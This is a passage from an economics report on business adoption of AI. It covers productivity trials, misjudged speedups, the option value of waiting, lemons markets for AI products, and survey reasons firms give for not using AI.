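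*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with 6% overall. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers gives a speedup of about 20%, but only under assumptions chosen to favour a large speedup.

The refusals are evidence that developers believe AI now saves a lot of time, but they don't prove that it does, because developers in the first trial believed the same and were wrong. METR thinks the speedup has probably grown since early 2025 but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much.

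Users now report much larger gains from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Value should rise less than speed because people also use AI for things that hardly matter. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR was able to check the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and it concluded that both had overstated it.

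People may make this error partly because they forget how long the tool takes to use. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. People predicted their time without AI fairly well (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but with AI they expected to need 43 seconds and took 86. They expected AI to save them about 56 seconds, but it saved less than eight, and on the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average.

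Experience with AI made this worse. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two without it, and they were more convinced that it was faster. An hour of trying AI may therefore not correct a user's belief about it. But these tasks are much smaller than most paid work. In one of the studies, AI also reduced the effort people reported, so some may have been happy to spend a few more seconds on a task if it took less thought.

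### Ignoring good advice

People also underrate AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and then estimated it again. The researchers told some doctors that the result was an AI prediction and others that it came from a dipstick test, which doctors use routinely. Both were equally accurate, but doctors adjusted their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. If a dipstick result moved a doctor's estimate by 20 percentage points, the same information from the AI would move it by about 12. Around a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI.

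This evidence is unusually clean because only the label differed. The doctors had years of experience with dipsticks and had to take the AI's accuracy on trust, so giving the AI's result less weight may have been reasonable, but ignoring it altogether is harder to defend.

Experts may be more likely than other people to reject correct advice from AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of an online panel answered questions about tutoring, sometimes with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was right, tutors answered incorrectly more often than the panel in three of the formats used to present its suggestions. There was no significant difference when the AI explained its reasoning in text.

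*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams relied on AI both too little and too much. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and AI led them to abandon a correct answer 1.7% of the time. These percentages have different denominators, so we can't tell from them which error lost teams more points. Being good at quizzes did not make a team good at using AI, as one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied on it too much.

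Doctors can also trust AI too much. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians had enough information to see that the classification was wrong, but they followed it anyway. In one experiment, they didn't notice that the treatment never worked. The Danish doctors had formed a view of each patient before they saw the AI's result, which may have made the result easier to resist. If so, whether experts overrate or underrate AI could depend on something as minor as whether they see its answer before forming their own.

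### What executives know

Most users in these studies judged their own work, whereas executives have to judge a whole firm's, usually from secondhand information. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Since 69% of the firms used AI, the great majority of executives at those firms must also have reported no effect.

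The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States, however, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Only 75% of executives expect their firms to be using AI within three years, barely more than now, so most of the predicted productivity gain would have to come from firms that already use AI and have not yet noticed any.

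These beliefs are less contradictory than they sound. The survey measures productivity as sales per employee. If AI saves a bookkeeper two hours a week and the bookkeeper spends them checking invoices more carefully, the work gets better but sales per employee stay the same. A rise of 1.4% over three years is also less than half a percent a year, which an ordinary change in orders could easily hide. A 4% gain would be harder to miss, so the fact that nine in ten executives report no effect is some reason to think that the European estimate is too high, or that most firms get much less than the average.

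Executives have little experience of their own on which to base the forecast, as they use AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They learn little about how AI would cope with insurance claims from using a chatbot to tidy up a speech. A chief executive can know what claims processing costs without doing it, and can ask the people who do, but their answers may be unreliable. The programmers in METR's first trial would have told their boss in good faith that AI saved them a fifth of their time. Employees who fear for their jobs might instead play down the benefits, as the cutters in Sialkot did.

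Executives who seldom use AI themselves depend on other people's impressions of it, unless somebody in the firm has measured its effect properly. A forecast of 1.4% is therefore probably best read as an educated guess, though limited personal use doesn't show that the executives are wrong.

### Giving up after a trial

A firm that tries AI and then drops it might seem better informed than one that never tried it. The published adoption rates don't show how many firms have dropped it. If the rate rises from 18% to 25%, seven firms in 100 may have started using AI and none stopped, or 12 may have started and five stopped.

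Whether a decision to stop using AI is informed depends on the trial behind it. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital whose own pilot compared only the two groups of doctors would have had good reason to cancel its subscription, without learning that GPT-4 could score much higher alone.

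*From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured workflow with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed. Average accuracy was 82% to 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The two trials used different systems, so the workflow may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the hospital with the disappointing pilot could easily have rejected a useful tool because nobody had worked out how to use it.

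A firm can check for this by also scoring the AI's unaided work. If the AI does badly alone on the firm's own cases, the decision to drop it is probably well informed. If it does well alone but staff do no better with it than without it, the trial mostly tested how staff used it.

Untrained users can lose nearly all of the benefit. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with help from either an AI model or any other source they liked. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that the models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%. But these scores come from tidy written scenarios, and a real patient may leave out the symptom that matters. A high score for the AI alone shows that it could help, but not that people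 would easily get that help.

Alibaba's best agents are an example of informed rejection. They used the assistant in 18.3% of their chats, compared with 39.3% for the weakest agents, and in a later survey the highest-ranked agents liked it less. The assistant made their service worse, so they were right to be wary, and a manager who pushed them to use it more would have done harm. About 18% of all the agents with access never used it, and an adoption campaign would have treated them all as a problem.

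Company announcements about AI can be true but incomplete, as this experiment shows. Alibaba could truthfully have reported that service got faster and customers were happier, or that the best agents got worse and customers came back with the same problem as often as before. It gave the assistant to all its agents, including the top fifth, the day after the experiment ended, so a rollout is poor evidence that a tool works for everyone who gets it. Likewise, when a company announces that it is bringing back human staff, AI may have failed at only some of the work. Neither kind of announcement includes a comparison group.

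Most small firms may be unable to run a careful trial. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and could only narrow the slowdown to between 2% and 39%, a margin of about 18 points either way. Distinguishing a 4% gain from zero would require a margin of about 4 points, which would take more than 5,000 tasks by the same method. A ten-person firm that tests AI for a month can detect a very large gain or loss, but not a gain as small as the average that Aldasoro and colleagues found.

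## Can waiting be sensible for each firm and still reflect missing information?

A small firm that can't detect a 4% gain in a month's trial can put off the decision. In the meantime, the AI may improve, more facts may come out, or a similar firm may try it first. Any of these can make waiting the right choice. But if every firm waits for facts, perhaps nobody will produce them.

### A better system next year

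Suppose a freight company would have to spend $100,000 to connect an AI system to its booking software. Today's system would save $60,000 a year, and next year's would save $120,000. If the company installs today's system first, switching to next year's would require rework costing *R*. The company compares three plans over three years, ignoring interest.

| Plan | Result after three years |
|---|---|
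| Install now and never upgrade | $80,000 |
| Install now and upgrade after a year | $200,000 − *R* |
| Wait a year, then install | $140,000 |

Waiting always beats the first plan, and it beats the second if *R* is more than $60,000, the first year's saving, which is all the company gives up by waiting. The quality of next year's system doesn't affect this figure, as long as the system is worth upgrading to.

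The company could make the same argument a year later, with a still better system on the way. But waiting would then mean giving up $120,000, so rework costing $80,000 would justify waiting this year but not next year.

Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers' expectations about future improvements strongly influence when they adopt a technology. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for this. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, modelled a firm that knows what the current technology is worth but not when a better one will arrive. In their model, announcing a new discovery can delay adoption of the technology already on sale.

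American steelmakers may have waited for this reason. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of the theory, Hoppe (2002) notes that the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12% of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. One model in the survey attributes such lags to firms waiting for a new technology to mature. The dates fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the steelmakers had misjudged the furnace.

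### Falling prices

AI is also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) compares this to a new car's price falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

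Almost anybody would wait for that car, but people pay for a car once, while firms mostly pay for AI as they use it. A firm that starts today will still get the lower price next year, so it doesn't miss the price cut by starting early. If the freight company's usage bill falls from $13,000 to $1,000, it will save $12,000 next year whether it installs the system now or later. The price cut doesn't reduce the $100,000 for integration, most of which probably pays for people's time.

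Falling prices are a much better reason to delay a one-time job than a recurring one. If a newspaper could have AI translate its whole archive for $130,000 today or $10,000 in a year, it should wait unless the delay would cost it more than $120,000.

The 13-fold figure is an average, and prices for particular levels of performance can fall much faster. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower general estimate of five- to tenfold a year. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become three to 18 times more expensive each year. A firm's bill should therefore fall sharply if it is content with last year's abilities, but may rise if it always wants the best model.

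### Skills take time

The case for waiting assumes that a firm gets the full saving as soon as it installs the system. Suppose instead that the freight company gets only half the saving in the first year of use, while staff learn the system and managers rearrange the work. If what they learn carries over to next year's system, installing now and upgrading gives $170,000 − *R* and waiting gives $80,000, so waiting is better only if *R* is more than $90,000. If the staff have to start learning again after the upgrade, installing now gives $110,000 − *R*, and waiting is better if *R* is more than $30,000.

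Either way, the first year looks bad, because the company spends $100,000 and saves $30,000. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a similar pattern across whole economies and called it the *productivity J-curve*. Firms that adopt a broadly useful technology also invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. Official statistics mostly miss these investments, so measured productivity growth is too low while firms are making them and too high later, when they pay off. In 2021, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above its official level if the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software were counted.

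This is evidence that firms had to build a great deal around their computers. It doesn't show that the firms that started first did best, or that AI skills last as long as computer skills. The European study in the previous section gives some support for starting early, since firms that invested more in training gained more from AI. But Hoppe describes a model in which each version of a technology requires its own skills, which slows the spread of new versions. How long AI skills stay useful probably depends on the skill. Knowing how to check an AI system's invoices should be useful for years, but tricks for working around one model's weaknesses may be worthless after the next release.

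The J-curve is also a convenient argument for anyone selling AI, because in the first year after adoption, a firm that is building useful skills can have the same accounts as a firm whose AI system will never earn back its cost.

### Waiting to find out whether it works

Even if AI stopped improving, a firm might wait because it expects to know more later. Suppose a clinic can spend $100,000 on an AI system and can't get the money back. The system has a 50% chance of saving $300,000 over its life and a 50% chance of saving nothing. The expected gain is $50,000, so buying looks worthwhile on a simple calculation.

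But suppose that in a year the clinic will know whether the system works, and that waiting would cost it $30,000 in savings if it does. By waiting, the clinic has a 50% chance of gaining $170,000 and otherwise spends nothing, for an expected gain of $85,000. The extra $35,000 is the *option value* of waiting, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment helped to make a standard idea in economics. If *p* is the chance that the system works, waiting is better when

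(1 − *p*) × money lost if it fails > *p* × savings missed if it works

The simple calculation favours buying if the chance of success is above 33%. If the clinic can wait, it should buy now only if the chance is above 77%. A manager would therefore be right to wait even with a 60% chance of tripling the clinic's money, though this may look timid.

The option value of waiting depends on how much the firm would lose if the system failed. Waiting has almost no option value for a chatbot subscription that the firm can cancel after a month, so uncertainty is a poor reason not to try one, though it is a much better reason not to rebuild a claims department around AI. This may be another reason why AI use is widespread but shallow.

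How much does a firm need to learn before it stops waiting? Richard Jensen's 1982 model, the starting point for this part of Hoppe's survey, has a firm that receives a stream of good and bad reports about a technology and updates its belief after each one. Suppose the clinic gets a good report 80% of the time if the system works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If it begins with a belief of *g* and has seen *n* reports, *k* of them good, its belief that the system works is

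*p* = 1 / [1 + (0.4/0.8)^*k* × (0.6/0.2)^(*n* − *k*) × (1 − *g*)/*g*]

Starting from 50%, three good reports and one bad one raise the clinic's belief to 73%. If it requires 77%, it keeps waiting, and one more good report takes it to 84%. (The right threshold would be somewhat different here, because each report settles only part of the question.)

In Jensen's model the reports are free, so firms eventually adopt any profitable technology. Hoppe explains that when information costs money, a firm may stop looking after a few discouraging results and reject a profitable technology for good. That decision could be rational and still be an information failure under the definition used here, because the facts cost too much to get. Jensen's model also assumes that the technology never changes, so old reports stay valid, whereas AI does change and reports about it go out of date.

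### Letting somebody else go first

Reports have to come from somebody who has tried the system. Suppose ten similar veterinary practices are considering the same AI system. A proper test costs $20,000 and would settle for all ten whether it works. The system has a 30% chance of working, in which case it would be worth $50,000 to each practice. A single practice can expect to gain $15,000 from the test, less than it costs, so none of them runs it, although the ten together could expect to gain $150,000. Each practice is right to decline, but if the system does work, they jointly miss out on $500,000.

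The problem remains even when a single practice would expect to profit from testing. If the chance of success is 50%, the practice that runs the test expects to gain $25,000 and pays $20,000. Its neighbours expect the same gain without paying, so each practice would prefer another to go first. Suppose all ten must decide at the same time, and each decides at random. Testing gives an average of $5,000, and waiting gives $25,000 if somebody else tests, so the two are equally good when there is a 20% chance that somebody else tests. There is then a 78% chance that nobody tests. With only two practices, it would be 64%. Hoppe describes a fuller version of this game, by Mariotti, in which waiting has a cost and there is still some chance that no firm ever adopts.

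Studies of farmers provide some evidence that this happens. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) found that farmers in India earned more from new seed varieties when they or their neighbours had experience with them. But when deciding whether to plant the seeds, farmers did not fully take into account what the rest of the village would learn. In northern Mozambique, Bandiera and Rasul (2006) found that farmers were more likely to take up sunflower if they knew a few people who had done so, but less likely if they knew many. We would expect this pattern if farmers who can watch many others put off their own trials. However, Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, call the evidence on learning from others somewhat mixed, and cite work in which neighbours' information had very little effect on fertiliser use.

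Businesses learn most from others like them. If returns to AI vary as much as the previous section suggests, a veterinary practice can learn a lot from another practice and very little from a bank. So free-riding should be most common among similar businesses. Those that do unusual work have less reason to wait for others' results, but they also have fewer results to learn from.

A firm can lose income by waiting while a competitor adopts. Suppose two rival firms each earn $10 million a year. If only one adopts a new technology, it earns $16 million and the other earns $7 million. If both adopt, each earns $11 million. Hoppe's survey shows that such rivalry can start a race to adopt first, with firms adopting earlier than they would if they had the market to themselves. A firm that expects its rivals to take its customers therefore has less reason to wait and watch them experiment. The ten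 veterinary practices might be less willing to wait if they were all on the same street, competing for the same clients.

### When buyers can't see quality

So far, we have assumed that firms know which system they are considering. But a buyer who faces a dozen AI products with similar websites may not be able to tell the good ones from the bad. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how this problem can affect a market, using the example of secondhand cars, where a bad car is called a lemon.

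Suppose half of the AI systems for bookkeeping are good and half are lemons. A good one is worth $1,000 a month to a buyer and costs its maker $700 to supply. A lemon is worth $200 and costs $100. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $600. The makers of good systems can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only lemons remain. Buyers are then right to refuse to pay more than $200, even though each would gladly pay $800 for a system they knew was good, and its maker would profit from selling at that price.

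Bold and colleagues looked for this problem in Ugandan shops that sell farm supplies. They sent buyers posing as ordinary customers to 129 randomly chosen shops and had a laboratory test 369 samples of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser. On average, the samples were missing 31% of their nitrogen. None met the standard, and price had almost no relation to quality. They also bought seed sold as hybrid maize and grew it on experimental plots, where it yielded about as much as an equal mixture of real hybrid and the farmers' own seed.

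To find out what this did to profits, they grew maize on 450 plots with different combinations of seed and fertiliser. The products sold in shops returned 6.5% on average, while borrowing cost 20% to 25%. Genuine products would have returned 84%. Farmers seemed to know something was wrong, because on average they expected 38% of the nitrogen to be missing. On these figures, most were right not to buy, even though they would have profited from genuine products.

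Farmers would struggle to find an honest shop by trying several. The missing nitrogen lowered the harvest by about 0.7 tonnes a hectare, but ordinary differences between plots were about as large, so a farmer couldn't easily tell whether the fertiliser was to blame for a poor harvest. In a simulation based on the plots, only 12.5% of farmers were willing to pay the market price after five rounds of trying the fertiliser, and nearly two thirds of those were overoptimistic and bought fertiliser that wasn't profitable. The survey found a similar level of use, with 10% to 13% of farmers using urea in a given season. A new shop that sold only good fertiliser would struggle too, because only one farmer in five would pay more than the market price after one trial, and it would take about five trials for that share to reach 70%.

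### Was the fertiliser really bad?

The Ugandan finding that urea was missing nitrogen may be wrong. Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg (2022), in *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, reviewed fertiliser tests in the region and found that missing nitrogen in urea was extremely rare. They call the Ugandan result an outlier. Urea is hard to dilute without the buyer noticing, and so cheap that there is little to gain by trying.

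Laboratory error is a plausible explanation. In another study, researchers sent urea, which is 46% nitrogen when pure, to one laboratory in Uganda and another in the United States. The American laboratory found 46% in nearly every sample, while the Ugandan one reported anything from 20% to an impossible 70%. Bold and colleagues did, however, confirm that urea bought directly from a wholesaler contained 46%. Their finding about the seed doesn't depend on a nitrogen test, and the review doesn't cover seed.

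By Bold and colleagues' own yield estimates, good urea used with the poor seed from the shops would have returned just under 50%. If the urea was good, many of the farmers who thought they were sensibly avoiding a bad product were passing up a profitable investment.

Farmers in Tanzania made that mistake about quality. *Misperceived quality* reports that fertiliser sold in one important farming region met industry standards, but farmers believed sellers had tampered with it, and they would pay more if somebody verified the quality. Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (2024), in *Restoring Trust*, then tested whether publishing the results would help. They randomly divided the Morogoro region's markets into two groups. In one group, they gave shops posters and pamphlets saying the urea tested in that market was good, and held meetings in nearby villages to explain the results. A well-trusted local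 university took part.

The share of farmers using urea rose by 10 percentage points, or 27%, mostly because of people who had not used fertiliser before. The average farmer's concern about quality fell by 30%. This is good evidence of an information failure that sellers had not fixed on their own. But the trial found no statistically significant rise in maize yields, so it doesn't show that the new users were better off.

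### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, created a market for AI systems in which some were lemons, or low-quality systems. They paid 330 people to make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a loan application should succeed. Each time, people could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group.

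Some people saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was informative but imperfect because a third of the lemons also had a high score. The table shows how often someone choosing at random would get a correct answer from the AI, compared with the roughly 55% the researchers expected people to get right alone.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Choosing from all ten | Choosing only from those labelled accurate |
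|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

To earn the most, people should therefore have used AI every time when there were three lemons, only with the labels when there were six, and never when there were nine. Instead, they used it for 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely improved their guesses. The researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it. That is harsher than the real market, but businesses also have trouble gaining experience with products that change every few months.

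The labels helped people choose better AI systems but did not make them use AI more often. The better choices raised their scores by about 1.2 correct answers out of ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 when there were six. With nine lemons, there was no clear improvement. Counting adopters would therefore have missed the labels' benefit.

Another group of 30 people faced nine lemons but could see exactly which system was good. They could have been right 90% of the time by always using it, but they handed over only 58% of decisions and each got about five fewer answers right as a result. Hidden quality can't explain this, since they knew which system was good. Some may have overrated their own judgement, distrusted the AI or preferred to decide for themselves.

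The stakes were only about ten pence a decision, so people had little to lose by doing a task themselves because they found it interesting. The lemons were also strangely bad, since they were wrong 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and anyone who did the opposite of what they advised would be right 85% of the time. A real lemon is more likely to be right often enough to seem trustworthy. Because the researchers fixed the price, good sellers could not leave the market as they do in Akerlof's account.

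### Audits, warranties and published trials

A firm can be right to hold off on buying AI even when the market is failing to supply the information that would make its caution unnecessary. Telling the firm to buy anyway would be bad advice, but someone could still produce the missing information.

An independent audit is the closest equivalent to the fertiliser test in Tanzania. It would work best for qualities that are the same for every buyer, such as whether a product stores customers' data securely. Accuracy is harder to audit, because fertiliser with 46% nitrogen has the same nitrogen content on any farm, while an AI system that reads one wholesaler's invoices perfectly may fail on another's. Buyers can't rely on sellers to publish unflattering results. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that compulsory labels have improved choices in restaurants and food shops, but also that public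 ratings led some healthcare providers to select their patients. An AI company could similarly tune its product to the audit.

A buyer would need less information if the seller offered a warranty. Suppose two companies each charge a wholesaler $10 to process an invoice, and each considers promising to pay $500 for every error that gets through. The promise would cost $5 an invoice for a company whose system makes such errors on 1% of invoices. At an error rate of 10% it would cost $50, far more than the fee, so the less reliable company couldn't afford to offer it. The wholesaler could then choose the right system without knowing either error rate or working out its own reliability threshold. But a wholesaler who is fully compensated for errors has little reason to check anything, and the two sides may argue about whether the AI or a smudged scan caused a mistake. Insurers' reluctance to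 cover AI also suggests that many sellers would find the promise hard to price.

Published trials would most directly help firms that are waiting for each other. The ten veterinary practices could each pay $2,000 towards a shared test, from which each expects to gain $15,000 even at the lower chance of success. A trade association could organise this, provided it published failures as well as successes. Neither a shared test nor an audit would change the freight company's decision if its rework would cost $80,000, because it already has the facts and is right to wait a year.

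Because AI models change often, a useful trial report would also include facts that should go out of date more slowly than accuracy figures, such as how long it took to connect the system, how many hours staff spent checking its work and what its mistakes cost.

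## What reasons do firms give for not using AI?

The firms in the examples above were all considering AI, but many real non-users may never have considered it. In most surveys, the reason they give most often is that AI has no use in their business. That answer can be correct, or it can mean that nobody at the firm has looked for a use.

### What the surveys found

In its AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, 56% of the total, to choose one or more reasons from a list. In North Carolina, about 63% of these firms chose "not applicable". About 22% chose lack of knowledge and 22% privacy or security, while only 7% chose cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers (Smith, *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses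 Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that the state closely matches the country on the measures of AI use it compares, but it doesn't compare the reasons.

JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) gives a much higher national figure, nearly 82%, for firms with fewer than five employees. This is doubtful because such firms are more than half of all firms, so if the overall share were 63%, only about 38% of larger firms could have chosen "not applicable". The 82% may have been confused with the share of all firms that did not report using AI or with the overall result of an earlier supplement, since it is close to both.

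That supplement ran from December 2023 to February 2024. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that 80.9% of firms with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to them, and 7.3% said they did not know what it could do. About 71% of firms had no plans then, so nearly six in ten American firms thought AI did not apply to them. The same calculation for North Carolina two years later gives a little over a third of firms.

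Hair salons and dry cleaners did not change their work that much in two years. AI improved, and the broader wording that the bureau adopted in November 2025 makes AI harder to rule out. But some firms may also have learned of uses they had missed. Bonney and colleagues suspected in 2024 that some firms that knew little about AI had ticked "not applicable", and the share admitting to a lack of knowledge was three times as high in the later figures. (Privacy concerns rose about as much, so respondents may simply have ticked more boxes.)

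Surveys in other countries word the question differently. For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government study, interviewers telephoned the person responsible for technology at 3,500 firms and asked what prevented the firm from adopting AI. Leaver (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports on an Australian survey that asks small and medium firms why they don't intend to use AI in the next 12 months. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gives reasons for firms that have considered AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, presents Eurostat's results.

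| Place and date | Firms answering | AI has no use for the firm | Lack of knowledge or skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Dec 2023 to Feb 2024 | No plans to use AI | 81% | 7% |
| North Carolina, Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 | No plans to use AI | 63% | 22% |
| Britain, Feb to May 2025 | No plans to use AI, 5 or more employees | 81% | 59% |
| Australia, Dec 2025 to Feb 2026 | No plans to use AI, small and medium firms | 54% | 19% |
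| European Union, 2025 | Considered AI but don't use it, 10 or more employees | 18% | 70% |

In Australia, by contrast, the most common reason was distrust of AI's decisions or a wish to keep human control, cited by 65%. The Federal Reserve surveyed small American employers in autumn 2025 for Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026). Among those with no plans to use AI, over half said it was not applicable, and 30% preferred not to use it.

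Lacking a use for AI is a significant barrier for more British firms than ethical concerns are. About 71% of firms had not identified a use, and 62% of those called this a significant barrier, or 44% of all firms. Another barrier, ethical concerns, was significant for about 18% of all firms, since 22% cited it and 80% of those rated it significant. DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier, but that is true only among the firms that cited them.

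### What "not applicable" can mean

Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, analysed more than 8,500 written answers that American small businesses gave in autumn 2024. One respondent saw no use for AI because the business was a restaurant, but another restaurant used it for marketing and menu ideas. The first restaurant presumably needs customers too, so its answer accounts for the cooking but overlooks office work such as marketing.

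The owner's answer could still be correct. Suppose the owner spends ten minutes a week on menus and adverts, and AI would halve that. It would save about four hours a year, so if finding and learning a tool takes six hours, the owner is right not to bother this year. An owner who spends five hours a week on the same jobs would save 130 hours a year, but might give the survey the same answer.

Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues say they can't tell whether firms' reasons came from study and experiment or from gaps in knowledge. They suspect both, because businesses in the same sector disagree so much. DSIT's follow-up interviews also suggest both. A mid-sized retailer found it hard to picture a real use for AI in a shop, which is different from having looked for one and found nothing. Most interviewed firms with no plans to use AI still thought it was inevitable in their industry, so some probably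 meant that they weren't ready to adopt it yet.

Leaver treats the 54% in Australia as firms that lack relatable examples and calls this arguably the easiest barrier to address. That may be too optimistic, since the survey doesn't show what these firms would do if they saw such examples.

### Comparing non-users with users

One way to check a firm's claim that AI is inapplicable to its work is to compare the firm with AI users of the same size in the same industry. If 60 of 100 ten-person accounting firms use AI profitably, there is good reason to doubt the claim when a non-user among them makes it. If only three of 100 ten-person roofing firms use AI, the claim is more believable, though the other 97 may all have overlooked the same thing, as the Indonesian seaweed farmers did.

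DSIT's results allow a rough comparison, without the matching. Limited skills were a barrier for 60% of current AI users before they adopted it and for 59% of firms with no plans to use it, so a skills shortage does little to explain why one group adopted AI and the other didn't. The groups differ much more on having no identified use for AI, which was a barrier for 81% of firms with no plans but for no more than 40% of current users before they adopted.

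Users and non-users in that survey often work in different industries. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) avoids this problem by surveying only designers, of whom 359 used AI and 84 did not. Low usefulness was the only one of ten possible barriers that clearly set non-users apart, and 40.5% of non-users cited it. The two groups did not differ significantly on accuracy, ethical concerns or lack of awareness, so many users evidently have the same worries and use AI anyway.

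This makes perceived usefulness the belief most worth checking, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. The 84 may do a kind of design that AI is bad at. The users also answered after several sections about their use of AI, which could have affected what they said. A better study would match firms by size and industry, record how many hours each spends on tasks that AI can do, and measure what the users gained.

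As another check, the Census Bureau could count how many businesses that chose "not applicable" reported using AI a few months later, since it contacts the same businesses every 12 weeks for a year.

Researchers can also ask non-users what would change their minds. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports a survey of 373 Italians who didn't use chatbots. About 40% did not know of them or could not use them, and 70% of this group wanted help with understanding and using them. The other 60% had chosen not to use them, and about a third of these had no interest in ever doing so. The survey covered individuals, but asking firms the same question would help to distinguish those that don't know of AI or can't use it from those that have chosen not to.

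### Firms that considered AI and declined

Among the EU firms that had considered AI, 70% lacked expertise and 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, but only 18% said AI was not useful. Firms may change their minds about "not applicable" once they look into AI, but these figures don't prove it. Markeviciute goes further in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* and suggests that most companies see AI's potential, because only about 2% of medium-sized firms call it not useful.

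That 2% appears to be a share of all medium-sized firms, including those that never considered AI. Comparing Markeviciute's figures with the EU-wide percentages suggests that only 12% to 15% of medium-sized firms had considered AI and turned it down. The figures therefore don't show what firms that never considered AI think of it.

We can't use even the 18% to estimate how many other firms would find AI useful. Suppose AI would be useful to 40 of 100 non-users and useless to the other 60. Firms consider AI only if they think of a possible use, which 30 of the 40 and six of the 60 do. If all 36 judge correctly, six of them (17%) will call AI useless, although it would be useless to 60% of all non-users.

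Firms that have considered AI are better informed, and their answers are good evidence of what stops interested firms from using it. Many would apparently still need expertise and legal advice even if they were convinced that AI was useful.

British figures need similar care. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers to adopting AI in the previous three months, but some of them may have met none because they had no interest in AI. The ONS chart of barriers also leaves out the response that the business had not tried to use AI. Lack of expertise was again among the leading reasons, but even among firms with 100 to 249 employees only about 18% cited it, compared with 60% of all firms in DSIT's survey. The ONS survey's three-month limit may explain part of that gap.

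### Answers that fit two explanations

| Reason given | Most natural reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes too many mistakes | Caution | Missing information, if the firm tried an old model |
| Privacy or liability | Caution | Missing information, if a safe and legal tool exists |
| Cost | Caution | Missing information, if the firm overestimates the price |
| No knowledge or no identified need | Missing information | Caution, if looking would cost more than the likely gain |
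| Lack of skills | Other obstacle | Missing information, if nobody can judge the products |
| Regulation | Other obstacle | Missing information, if the rules allow more than the firm thinks |
| Staff resistance | Other obstacle | Caution, if staff know that the tool makes their work worse |
| Fear of blame | Other obstacle | Caution, if the firm itself stands to lose too much |

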